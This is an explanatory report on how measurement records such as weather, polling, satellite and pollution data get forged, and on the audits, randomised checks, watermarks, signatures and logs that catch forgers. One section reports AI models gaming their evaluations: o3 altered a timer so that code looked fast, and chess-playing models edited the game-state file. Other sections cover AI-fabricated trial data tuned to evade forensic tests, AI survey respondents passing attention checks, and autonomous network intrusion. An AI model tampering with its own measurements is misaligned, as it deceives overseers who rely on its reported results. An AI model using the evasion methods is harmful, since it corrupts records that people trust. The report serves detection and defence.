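In 2023, Taloni, Giannaccare and other Italian researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, invent a clinical trial. *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (Pesquisa FAPESP, 2024) reports that the model made up data for 300 patients with keratoconus, a disease that distorts the cornea, and that the data made one type of transplant look better than another. A real trial with 77 patients had found that the two types gave similar results for up to two years.

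Two biostatisticians, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, examined the invented data for the journal *Nature*. They found that some patients' names didn't fit their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eye test results before surgery were unrelated to those afterwards. Weather services flag similar faults, such as repeated values or a maximum below the minimum.

Uneven last digits can expose a forger quickly. If thermometers report to a tenth of a degree, about 20% of readings should end in 7 or 8. Suppose 30% of a forger's invented readings do. A test for those two digits with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have a 90% chance of catching the forger after about 330 readings, or 11 days of daily readings from 30 stations.

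Wilkinson told the magazine Medical Technology that the AI-generated datasets he had seen would fail "even modest scrutiny". He added that unskilled people commit most data fraud, and they wouldn't know what to ask the AI for.

Detailed instructions can make AI-fabricated data harder to detect. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and seven colleagues had GPT-4o make 12 datasets, ran 304 forensic tests on them, and found 103 signs of fabrication. They then gave a custom version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such signs. The same number of tests on 12 new datasets from this version found only 14 signs, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. Once an expert has written such instructions, people with no knowledge of statistics can use them.

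Even 14 signs may be no more than real data would produce. If each test wrongly flagged real data 5% of the time, 304 tests would give about 15 false alarms. With about 25 independent tests per dataset, only three of 12 real datasets would pass all of them. The remaining flaws may still have been real, but counting them wouldn't have distinguished the invented data from genuine data.

Newer models still have trouble with relationships between measurements that nobody has described to them. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three models the averages and ranges from 1,000 real hip-fracture patients and asked each model for 1,000 artificial patient records. The purpose was to help researchers prepare their analyses, not to deceive anyone. The artificial averages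 were mostly close to the real ones, but some correlations between pairs of measurements were not. The largest mismatch in each dataset was between 0.26 and 0.71, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. In 24 of the 1,000 records from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the patient had received more therapy than their hospital stay allowed, which was true of none of the real records.

Forging weather data is easier than inventing patients. Weather archives are often public, so a forger can calculate how the 30 thermometers normally vary together. The forger can also start from real readings. Adding 0.3 °C to each one leaves the last digits as evenly spread as before and the correlations unchanged. AI helps more when the forger has to invent data from scratch, such as for a new volunteer station or a storm that never happened.

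### Fake people in opinion polls

An online poll is a shared measurement that uses people as its instruments, and it has much the same weakness as an open network of volunteer weather stations. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI respondent, based on OpenAI's o4-mini model, that took on a new identity for each trial and answered in character.

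Pollsters use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to remove careless people and simple programs. Westwood's respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of 20 different checks. Some researchers also set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The respondent declined 97.7% of these. However, it named 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considered unrealistically high for a typical person.

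A forger wouldn't need many fake respondents to change a close result. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead. That is at most about 3% of an average sample, far below the one-half limit for outvoting false instruments. Staying below that limit guarantees only that the result falls within the range of honest answers, which in a close election includes both outcomes.

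According to Westwood, polls that recruit people by postal address are probably immune, for much the same reason that it is hard to add an invented station to a network whose operator installs every thermometer. In open online polls, forgers would still need the polling company to select their accounts.

There is less evidence that this is happening. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, in which fewer than 1% contained text that was probably not written by a person. At a 13th company, Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 16% of 400 responses did. Those responses were of poor quality, which suggests that they came from older automated scripts rather than modern AI.

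The detector in that study caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With samples of that size, the true miss rate or false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. The survey company Prolific built the detector and funded the study, and it hasn't let outside researchers test the tool. The study tested five AI systems but not Westwood's respondent, and a forger who knew how the detector worked might do much better than those five.

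Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's paper and two later ones overstate the threat. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the view that people are still the bigger problem also has independent support. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, the researcher Litman describes a global industry of people who fill out surveys for money, often from countries the survey isn't meant for. Dishonest respondents were already cheap, so AI has less of a price advantage in surveys than it would in forging satellite data.

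### Satellite pictures anyone can make

On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users generate satellite images with AI by describing what they wanted to see. NPR's reporters quickly made images of a fire on Iran's Kharg Island and a flood around the US Capitol, neither of which had happened. Google withdrew the tool the next day, as NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports.

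The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes using a Google tool to make a picture with a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. Google had said that an invisible watermark would let people check whether a picture came from the tool. The article says that researchers soon disproved this, and that few people who come across a dramatic picture would check anyway.

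People have already used fakes like these in wartime. Early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian media carried apparently AI-generated pictures of damage to a US base in Bahrain. Real satellite images later showed that the base had been damaged, but in a different way. The fakes deceived people who saw them online, but they didn't change any satellite's data, so anyone who obtained an image of the base directly from a satellite operator could expose them.

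Software can also look for traces of AI in the picture itself. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, trained five detectors on real and artificial overhead images, then tested them on images from familiar sources, on fakes from AI generators that were not in the training data, and on those fakes mixed with real images from unfamiliar collections. The table shows four of the detectors. The fifth did poorly even on familiar images.

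| Detector | Familiar images: fakes caught / false alarms | New generators: fakes caught / false alarms | New generators and new real images: fakes caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% / 1% | 79% / 2% | 79% / 18% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% / 1% | 72% / 3% | 72% / 7% |
| SimLBR | 95% / 7% | 78% / 8% | 78% / 21% |
| Co-Spy | 100% / 10% | 83% / 11% | 83% / 46% |

A forger who knows about a detector can choose a generator it wasn't trained on, so the first column of results overstates the detector's likely performance. False alarms are the bigger problem for an archive. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 images are fake, and both the fakes and the real images come from sources outside the detector's training data. DINOv3-sup would catch about 72 fakes and flag about 7,000 real images, so 99% of its flags would be wrong. The detector could still help an analyst who has other reasons to doubt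 a particular picture.

Finding a small edit within a real image is harder still. Arndt and colleagues scored software on how well it marked the altered part of a picture, where 1 is perfect. One program scored 0.95 on the kind of edits it had trained on but 0.27 on the researchers' more varied set. After training on the new set, it reached 0.80.

### When break-ins become cheap

Believable data is useless to a forger who can't get it into the record. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working without human help, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

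The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. No security team was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real weather service might notice the intruder, and the public versions of these models might refuse to help. Refusals offer less protection once similar abilities reach models that anyone can download and modify. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute says that downloadable models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months on its 2025 cyber tests. It says the gap has since narrowed, but it doesn't assume that downloadable models will match the most recent advances.

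Easier break-ins make it harder to justify assuming that f, the number of false instruments, is small. Suppose 30 separate operators each run one thermometer, and a forger tries to break into all of them. The forger controls the median if 15 of the break-ins succeed. The table compares this case with 30 thermometers that all depend on one supplier.

| Chance that each break-in succeeds | Chance of controlling at least 15 of 30 separate operators | Chance of controlling all 30 through one supplier |
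|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02% | 20% |
| 30% | 1.7% | 30% |
| 40% | 18% | 40% |
| 50% | 57% | 50% |

Separate operators protect very well when break-ins usually fail. But the protection shrinks quickly as the chance of success rises, and at 50% they are no safer than the single supplier. A forger can raise that chance, and so move down the table, by trying again. If one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, three independent attempts succeed at least once 49% of the time, and at $50 each the forger could afford them.

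Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and operators who noticed a failed one could warn the others. The lack of active defenders in the AI Security Institute's test therefore matters a lot. A network that detects attempts and shares warnings can keep f small even when each attempt costs almost nothing. Without such defences, an operator has no good reason to assume a forger would stop at a few stations.

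AI has not made physical tampering easier in the same way. Someone who wants to warm thermometers at 30 sites with a hairdryer still has to visit each site, or pay people who might tell others about it.

### Practising against the checks

Learning the checks on weather data was never very hard, because weather services publish many of their rules so that researchers can judge the results. AI mainly reduces the work of reading the rules, building a working copy of the checks and adjusting false data until it passes.

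Suppose a check catches 95% of forged records when forgers submit their first attempt. That rate doesn't apply to a forger who has a copy of the check, because they can test different records until one passes, which takes 20 tries on average. A person might need weeks to prepare 20 believable records by hand, while a computer might need minutes.

In *Deceptive Skies*, Uludag, Veksler and colleagues (2024) report that computer-generated false drone-sensor readings deceived two machine-learning detectors more than 80% of the time on average.

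Practice of this kind doesn't help against a measurement that someone else holds, such as a technician's reading from a calibrated thermometer.

### AI systems that falsify their own results

An AI system may also falsify measurements without a human forger if it has access to the instrument people use to judge it. In June 2025, METR, a group that tests AI models, reported that when it asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, the model instead altered the timer so that the program appeared fast. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set. METR thought this was partly because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

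Also in 2025, Palisade Research told AI models to beat a strong chess program. Some of them falsified the record of the game by editing the file that stored the positions of the pieces.

The risk of falsification is greater when an AI system is responsible for an outcome and can also alter the measurement of it. The models in these cases were in that position, because the temporary files they altered in a test determined their score. An AI system that only archives temperatures has no such incentive, so these cases don't show that AI systems are likely to falsify weather data. But if a city asked an AI system to reduce air pollution and let it maintain the monitors' software, the system would be in the same position as the Chinese officials who reported on their own air. The city could prevent this by giving someone else control of the monitors.

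Researchers had begun studying how to detect this kind of tampering before these cases appeared. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) created four sets of test problems in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In one set, several sensors monitor a diamond, and the detector must determine whether the diamond is really there when all the sensors report that it is. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the problems but still made avoidable errors. In a follow-up later that year, they treated tampering as part of the wider problem of training a detector on cases people can check and trusting it on cases they can't. The satellite-image detectors have the same difficulty with unfamiliar fakes.

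### What checkers gain

AI can also learn routine quality control. In *Deep-Learning-Based Precipitation Observation Quality Control*, Sha and colleagues (2021) trained software on rainfall readings from British Columbia that people had sorted into good and bad. The software compares each reading with the pattern of rain and the height of the land around the station. It missed fewer than 15% of the bad readings and wrongly flagged fewer than 15% of the good ones.

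Software with those error rates is useful in a sparse mountain network, where simple comparisons between neighbours often fail. The rates would be far too high for automatic deletion in a large archive. If 25 of 10,000 readings were bad and both error rates were 15%, the software would catch about 21 of them and flag nearly 1,500 good readings. By comparison, GHCN-Daily's wide limits wrongly flag fewer than one good value in 20,000. Software trained on past decisions also learns mostly about accidental errors, because few of its examples are known forgeries.

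The bigger gain may be in labour. GHCN-Daily's reviewers needed five minutes per value, so checking all 3.6 million flagged values would take one person about 150 years of full-time work. If an AI system could do each review for five cents, the job would cost $180,000. The system could also search old observers' notes for station moves, or compare a scanned form with the archived number, which might expose someone who had edited the archive but not the paper.

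Accuracy would limit such a search more than cost would. Suppose an AI system reviews 100,000 values that have passed every test, and one in 400 is wrong. If the system wrongly flags 1% of the correct values, it will produce about 1,000 false leads, compared with 250 actual errors. Checking the flagged values with a second AI system would remove fewer false leads than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. People would still have to investigate the remaining leads, preferably with evidence that the AI systems hadn't used.

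AI can also reduce the work of comparing networks that were never designed to work together. The arithmetic was always easy, but somebody had to collect the data, convert the formats and learn each network's quirks. A checker might compare the 30 thermometers with electricity demand, river temperatures and the dates when lakes freeze. A forger would then have to keep the false readings consistent with all of these records and any others the checker might later think of using.

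More comparisons don't always improve detection, however. The 30 thermometers form 435 pairs. Testing every pair each day with a limit of three standard deviations would raise about 430 false alarms a year, compared with about 30 for testing each station against the others' average. None of the extra tests would reveal an equal shift at all 30 stations.

AI helps checkers most when they have independent records that nobody has had time to use. It helps much less when every record comes from the same operator, because if the false data are consistent, a more thorough search may still find nothing wrong.

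### Is there a case on record?

A brief news search in December 2026 found no report of anyone using AI to falsify a public observing network's data. That doesn't establish that it has never happened, because the search was limited and a successful forgery would not appear in the news. The closest case in this report is the AI-generated pictures of the Bahrain base, which imitated satellite data but did not enter a satellite operator's records. The GenCast attack on weather forecasts was a research simulation.

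The known falsifications of public measurements needed much simpler technology than AI. Officials in Xi'an used cotton yarn, and if someone tampered with the Paris thermometer, they may have needed only a hairdryer. Forgers who can use such simple methods have little reason to turn to AI until better checks stop those methods from working.

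## Do unpredictable checks catch a forger who has studied them?

A forger can practise against a published quality-control rule because it gives the same result for the same data every time. Random checks prevent this. If an agency draws three of the 30 stations at random each month and sends technicians to them with calibrated thermometers, even a forger who knows exactly how the draw works can't tell which three stations to avoid.

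Random checks work well against a forger who falsifies many stations, but much less well against a forger who needs to falsify only one. They also fail if the forger can influence which stations are selected or learn the selection early.

### When people know the schedule

Some air monitors in the United States have run only one day in six, on a predictable schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found significantly worse air on the other five days. Pollution fell briefly on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods when a city risked breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the improvement.

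Nobody had to tamper with a monitor, because accurate readings for the day gave a misleading picture of the week, much as Volkswagen's laboratory results did not hold outside the laboratory. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), which audits the US Environmental Protection Agency, some monitors still run on a predictable schedule, typically once every three, six or 12 days. If the agency chose the days at random, it would have to keep them secret from city governments as well as factories.

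People can also learn a schedule that nobody has published. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial in Chile in which inspectors visited market vendors who were selling fish illegally. Mystery shoppers checked what the vendors sold when no inspector was there. The vendors responded to the inspections by hiding or freezing the fish. Predictable visits worked less well than unpredictable ones. More frequent visits also worked less well because they helped vendors learn the inspectors' routines sooner, according to the Cato Institute's summary of the trial.

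A forger can't predict truly random inspections, but can still learn from each visit what the inspectors look for and what they miss.

### How often should an agency check?

Economists and mathematicians study this question with inspection games, which model an inspector with limited resources and someone who may gain by breaking the rules. Suppose the operator of a weather station can earn €2,000 by falsifying a month's readings, but loses €18,000 if an audit catches it. An audit costs the agency €500 and always finds falsification in time to prevent harm. An undetected falsification costs the agency €10,000.

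| | Operator reports honestly | Operator falsifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency audits** | Agency −€500, operator €0 | Agency −€500, operator −€18,000 |
| **Agency doesn't audit** | Agency €0, operator €0 | Agency −€10,000, operator +€2,000 |

No fixed choice by the agency or the operator is stable. If the agency always audits, the operator stays honest and the audits waste money. If the agency then stops auditing, the operator starts to falsify, which gives the agency a reason to audit again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both sides choose at random and neither can do better by changing only its own odds.

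The agency's audit probability, p, must make falsifying worth exactly nothing on average:

2,000 × (1 − p) − 18,000 × p = 0, so p = 10%

The operator's probability of falsifying, q, must make the expected harm equal the cost of an audit:

10,000 × q = 500, so q = 5%

How often each side audits or falsifies depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty rose to €38,000, the agency could audit half as often, but the operator would still falsify 5% of the time.

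Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies similar reasoning to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine, and the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich's figures roughly fitted the first prediction but not the second. The city treasurer had complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, which made the checks less random than the model assumed.

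The agency can do better by announcing the odds of an audit. If it commits to auditing 11% of months, the operator loses €200 on average by falsifying. The agency then spends an average of €55 a month, compared with an average loss of €500 in the mixed equilibrium. This works only if the operator believes the announcement. Once everyone is honest, the agency will be tempted to save money by skipping audits, so it should publish a record of past visits that outsiders can check.

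A fixed number of visits creates another problem, because the operator can count them. If the agency can afford only one visit a year and makes it in March, the operator can falsify safely until January. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) calculates the best way to spread a limited number of inspections over time. With 12 months, one visit and a penalty nine times the gain, as in the example above, the chance of a visit should be 1 in 21 for each of the first 11 months and 10 in 21 for the last. The last month gets the highest chance because the visit deters falsification only until it is made. Even with this schedule, an operator who plans one falsification can expect to gain about 52% of its full value.

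The best schedule doesn't depend on how many falsifications the operator plans, so the agency can follow it without knowing whether it has already missed some. Giving each month a separate 11% chance of a visit would avoid the counting problem, since a visit in March wouldn't make it any safer for the operator to falsify data in April. The number of visits would then vary from year to year, so the agency would need a budget that could vary too.

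### Three audits among 30 thermometers

Suppose a forger has falsified 16 of the 30 stations, enough to control the median. An agency that audits three stations at random can choose them in 4,060 ways. The forger escapes only if all three are among the 14 honest stations, which happens in 364 of those choices, or about 9%. The audits therefore catch the forger about 91% of the time.

| False stations | Chance that three audits catch the forger | Chance that five audits catch the forger |
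|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 43% | 63% |
| 10 | 72% | 89% |
| 16 | 91% | 98.6% |

Voting among instruments fails when a forger controls most of the stations, but random audits work best in that case because a randomly chosen station is likely to be false. Catching such a forger doesn't take many more audits in a larger network. If a forger falsified 1,600 of 3,000 stations, three random audits would still find at least one false station about 90% of the time.

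Audits are weak against someone who needs to falsify only one station, such as a gambler whose bet depends on a single airport thermometer. Three audits a month would have a 72% chance of catching a forger who falsified one station all year, but only a 10% chance if the falsification lasted a month. A gambler who blew hot air on the thermometer for a few minutes would usually be finished before a technician arrived. The agency can improve its odds by auditing valuable targets more often. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where cheaters have more to gain, and that cheating will also be concentrated there.

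These percentages assume that an audit always finds tampering. If a technician noticed it only half the time, three audits would catch the forger with 16 false stations 61% of the time instead of 91%. A forger who alters readings through software could also switch the falsification off when the technician opens the gate, as Volkswagen's software did when it recognised a test. The agency should therefore compare the technician's measurements with earlier data as well as that day's. It should also keep the draw secret from anyone who could alter the readings, including an AI system that books the technicians' travel.

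### Who chooses the auditor?

A random audit won't help if the auditor lies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, often for less than it would have cost to take the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

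- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the cost of an honest audit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds of these back-checks but not the dates.
- In the second year, auditors whose results were closer to the back-checks earned more.

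Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of factories just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% in the back-checks. China's reports of blue-sky days show a similar pattern, but here independent measurements ruled out the possibility that the factories were aiming to comply by a narrow margin.

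Pollution can change in the days between two visits, so one mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied. But these changes should mostly cancel out across many factories. By this comparison, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share to roughly 5%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors.

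The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to factories under the old system, mainly because the dirtiest ones improved. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the dirtiest factories, which now had more reason to expect an accurate report. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimated reduction in emissions shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the analysis caps the readings from a few extremely polluting factories under the old system, though Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

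The trial can't isolate the effect of the random back-checks, because the new system introduced several changes at once. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus mattered too. Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks alone would have been a weak incentive, since an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still have attracted customers. A weather agency that hires outside inspectors should therefore not let station operators choose or pay them.

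### Adding a secret signal

Engineers can also make the system itself unpredictable. An intruder in a factory might record an hour of normal sensor readings and play them back while damaging the machinery. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares this to burglars replaying old security video during a break-in. The Stuxnet malware hid its attack on uranium centrifuges in Iran partly by replaying readings, according to *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*.

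In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its normal commands, then looks for the effect in the sensor readings. Replayed readings lack that effect because they were recorded under earlier signals.

Suppose a greenhouse controller secretly turns its heater slightly up or down at random each hour, raising or lowering the temperature by 0.25 °C. The thermometer's noise is 0.5 °C, so one reading is weak evidence of whether the data are real. The controller can count each departure from the expected temperature as positive if it is in the same direction as the secret change and negative if it isn't, then average the results. After 100 hours, the average would be about 0.25 °C for real readings and about zero for replayed ones. Each average would have a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.06 °C, so the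 two would be easy to tell apart.

The signal slightly disrupts whatever the controller is trying to keep steady, and a stronger signal is easier to detect but causes more disruption. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) calculated how to get the most detection for a given loss of control performance. The defender also needs a model of how the system responds. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) showed that software can learn a simple system's response while the system is running.

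Watermarking misses some falsifications, such as adding 0.3 °C to each real reading, because the response to the secret signal is still there. Weerakkody and colleagues note that it also fails if the forger knows both the system and the controller's commands, since the forger can then simulate the right response. They propose adding sensors whose behaviour depends on the state of the real system but also changes in a secret way. In a simulation with four water tanks, these sensors easily exposed a forger who had to guess the secret changes, but not one who knew them.

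These methods suit a greenhouse, factory or power plant, where the defender controls a heater or pump and knows roughly what effect it should have. A weather agency can't warm a region's air by a secret amount, but it could put a tiny heater inside each thermometer and switch it on briefly at secret times. This would expose a forger who replayed or invented the readings, but not someone who held a hairdryer near the sensor, because the thermometer would still respond to its own heater.

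### Choosing 15 clocks from 500

Computers, including those that collect data from instruments, often get the time from servers on the internet. They typically rely on only about four servers, so an attacker who controls a few of them may be able to shift the computer's clock. Rozen Schiff, Dolev and colleagues (2024), in *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol*, describe a defence called Khronos, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9523. It works in the background as follows:

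1. Khronos keeps a list of several hundred time servers, such as 500.
2. At each check, it picks 15 at random and asks them for the time.
3. It discards the five earliest and five latest answers.
4. If the remaining five are within 50 milliseconds of each other and reasonably close to the time it expects, it averages them. Otherwise it draws another 15.
5. After three failed draws, it asks every server on the list, again discards the lowest and highest thirds, and averages the rest.

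If the result differs from the computer's clock by more than about 30 milliseconds, Khronos treats this as an attack and corrects the clock.

Attackers need at least ten of the 15 servers to fill the middle third with false answers. With nine or fewer, either an honest answer remains in the middle third or the middle answers all lie between honest ones. If attackers control one seventh of the 500 servers, or about 71, they will get ten or more in about one draw in 320,000. Rozen Schiff and colleagues estimate that such attackers would need more than 20 years, on average, to shift a clock by 100 milliseconds. Attackers who knew in advance which 15 servers would be drawn would need to control only ten of those 15.

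The estimate assumes that attackers haven't taken over the list. An earlier version, Chronos, built its list by asking an internet directory for server addresses every hour for a day. *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (2020) shows that someone who falsified the directory's answers could fill the list with their own servers. The guarantee no longer holds once attackers control more than two thirds of the list, however randomly Chronos chooses from it. *Pitfalls of Provably Secure Systems in Internet* (2020) uses this to warn against proving one part of a system secure without examining what it depends on.

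The 2024 version rebuilds its list every two weeks and lets people add servers by hand, but it still normally uses the directory. A weather agency has the same problem if it picks stations to audit from an operator's list. The operator could leave the false stations off the list and still send in their readings.

### Hidden thermometers

An agency can also keep the locations of its reference instruments secret. Suppose it puts calibrated thermometers near three of the 30 stations. A forger who knows where they are, as with the public sites of a reference network, can falsify 16 of the other 27 stations without any of the false readings being compared with a calibrated thermometer's. If the agency chose the three sites at random and kept them secret, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of the 16 false stations had a calibrated thermometer nearby.

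A hidden thermometer can also detect small falsifications because, unlike a visiting technician, it keeps measuring for months. If it has the same daily noise as the station, and the agency knows the usual difference between the two sites, a year of comparisons will detect a constant bias of 0.16 °C about 90% of the time. The forger also can't switch off the falsification during an inspection, because the inspection is hidden.

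However, the agency gradually reveals where its hidden thermometers are by acting on their readings. If it accuses an operator soon after a station's readings go wrong, the operator may guess that one is nearby. A forger could even falsify stations one at a time to see which ones prompt a reaction. The agency would need to move its thermometers regularly and sometimes delay acting on what they show, and the delays would leave false data in use for longer.

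Secret checks may also weaken the public's trust in the network. People can't tell whether a hidden thermometer is well placed, or whether it exists at all. A dishonest agency could invent hidden readings to discredit a station it disliked, or ignore real ones that embarrassed it.

The agency can answer much of this objection by keeping only the locations and readings secret, and only for a limited time. It could announce in advance how many hidden thermometers it will use, how it will choose the sites and how large a difference will trigger an investigation. After a year, it could publish the locations, calibration records and all the readings, then move the thermometers. An outside body could receive copies of the readings as they arrive, so the agency couldn't quietly change them before publication.

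The Gujarat trial came close to this arrangement. At factories under the old system, the researchers hid the back-checks from the auditors, then published the overall results. But the secrecy may not have lasted. Some evidence suggests that auditors reported more accurately at those factories after a recent back-check, perhaps because they had realised that someone might repeat their measurements.

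## Can signatures and seals make sensor records trustworthy?

An agency that plans to publish a hidden thermometer's readings after a year could change them before then. Digital signatures and public logs can expose such a change, but they can't show that the readings were true to begin with. Treaty inspectors often have to rely on instruments inside the country they suspect, so they combine signatures with seals, several kinds of instrument and physical samples.

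### How a station signs a reading

Suppose station 12 measures 31.4 °C at 3 p.m. It signs the reading as follows:

1. When technicians install the station, a chip inside it generates a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key, which anyone may have.
2. The station writes a message containing its name, the time, the temperature and a serial number that rises by one with each message.
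3. It computes a hash of the message, which is a short fingerprint. Changing 31.4 to 31.5 would give a completely different hash.
4. It uses the hash and the private key to make a signature, then sends the message and the signature together.
5. The receiver computes the hash again from the message that arrived and uses the public key to check that the signature fits it.

If the check succeeds, someone with station 12's private key signed exactly this message, so nobody altered it on the way. The serial number reveals replayed messages and missing ones, such as when 4,017 follows 4,015. The signature doesn't prove that the station's clock was right, and any technician, intruder or AI system able to use the key could sign invented readings.

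The receiver must also know that the public key belongs to station 12. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties* describes how an international monitoring organisation solved this problem. The organisation is unnamed, but its work resembles that of the nuclear test-ban network. A team at each site watched the station generate its keys, then sent the public key to a central office under the team's own signatures. Several officials had to approve the key before the office issued a certificate linking it to the station, so no one person could register a false key. Even users who understood the procedure and thought it worked were unhappy with how much work it took.

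A simpler method uses the same secret key to make a code and to check it. Anyone who can check a reading can therefore also forge one, which is a serious weakness if dozens of rival governments want to check. Mukhortova compares the two methods in a conference poster on data from on-site nuclear inspections. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommended public keys for treaties with many members.

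### How a public log exposes later edits

Years later, someone who holds station 12's private key could sign a different reading for the same afternoon and replace the original with it. An append-only log makes the swap visible, because people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Web browsers already rely on such public logs to expose false website certificates.

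The log's operator hashes each signed reading, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. This top hash depends on every reading. The operator publishes it each day, and universities, newspapers and foreign weather services keep copies. If someone later changes a reading from 31.4 to 31.1, the recomputed top hash will no longer match the copies.

Checking one reading doesn't require the whole log. Thirty stations that each report once a day produce 10,950 entries a year, but the operator can prove that a particular reading is among them by supplying at most 14 other hashes. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

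These proofs show that the reading existed in this form by the time the operator published the top hash. The reading could still be false, but a forger had to falsify it before then. Suppose an insurance contract depends on the total of a summer's temperatures. A forger who can edit the archive in September knows exactly how many degrees to add. If the readings are logged daily, he has to alter June's readings in June, when he can only guess how many degrees he will need. If the station's history is logged too, and someone adds an invented 2010 thermometer change to it in 2026, the log shows that the entry is new.

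A dishonest log operator could show different top hashes to different people, so those who keep copies need to compare them. A reading that nobody submits won't appear in the log, but the gap in serial numbers would show that it was missing.

### A signed falsehood

If someone heats the air around a thermometer, as someone may have done in Paris, every step above still works. The thermometer correctly measures the hot air, the station signs the reading, and the log preserves it. The signature shows which device reported 22 °C, but the actual temperature at the airport may have been 17 °C.

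This problem is acute in networks that pay volunteers in cryptocurrency for their sensors' readings. Chiu, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) claim in *DePIN* that such networks have no adequate defence against it. They describe three threats to a sensor: tampering with the device, sending invented readings from a program that imitates it, and changing its surroundings. A secure chip can make the first two harder, but it can't stop an owner from moving the sensor to a more profitable spot or altering the air around it.

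The claim is a judgement in a short overview, and Chiu and colleagues did not test any defences. It is reasonable if an adequate defence must work for a lone sensor whose owner profits from false readings. Comparing neighbouring stations exposed the Paris spikes, but that check is impossible for a volunteer's sensor with no others nearby. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) still calls the authenticity of sensor readings a "last mile" problem. Its proposed remedies include secure software updates and certified hardware, which would protect the device but would not stop someone from altering the air around it.

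A network can at least make this kind of tampering harder. Someone heating one thermometer with a hairdryer would need a helper to heat a second one 50 metres away at the same time, and a camera might record them both.

### The nuclear test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. A country that secretly tests a bomb may also operate the nearest monitoring station. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, therefore has to plan for host countries that might forge their stations' data.

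According to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90% of them are running. The stations use four technologies:

| Technology | Stations | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves through the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sounds in the air |
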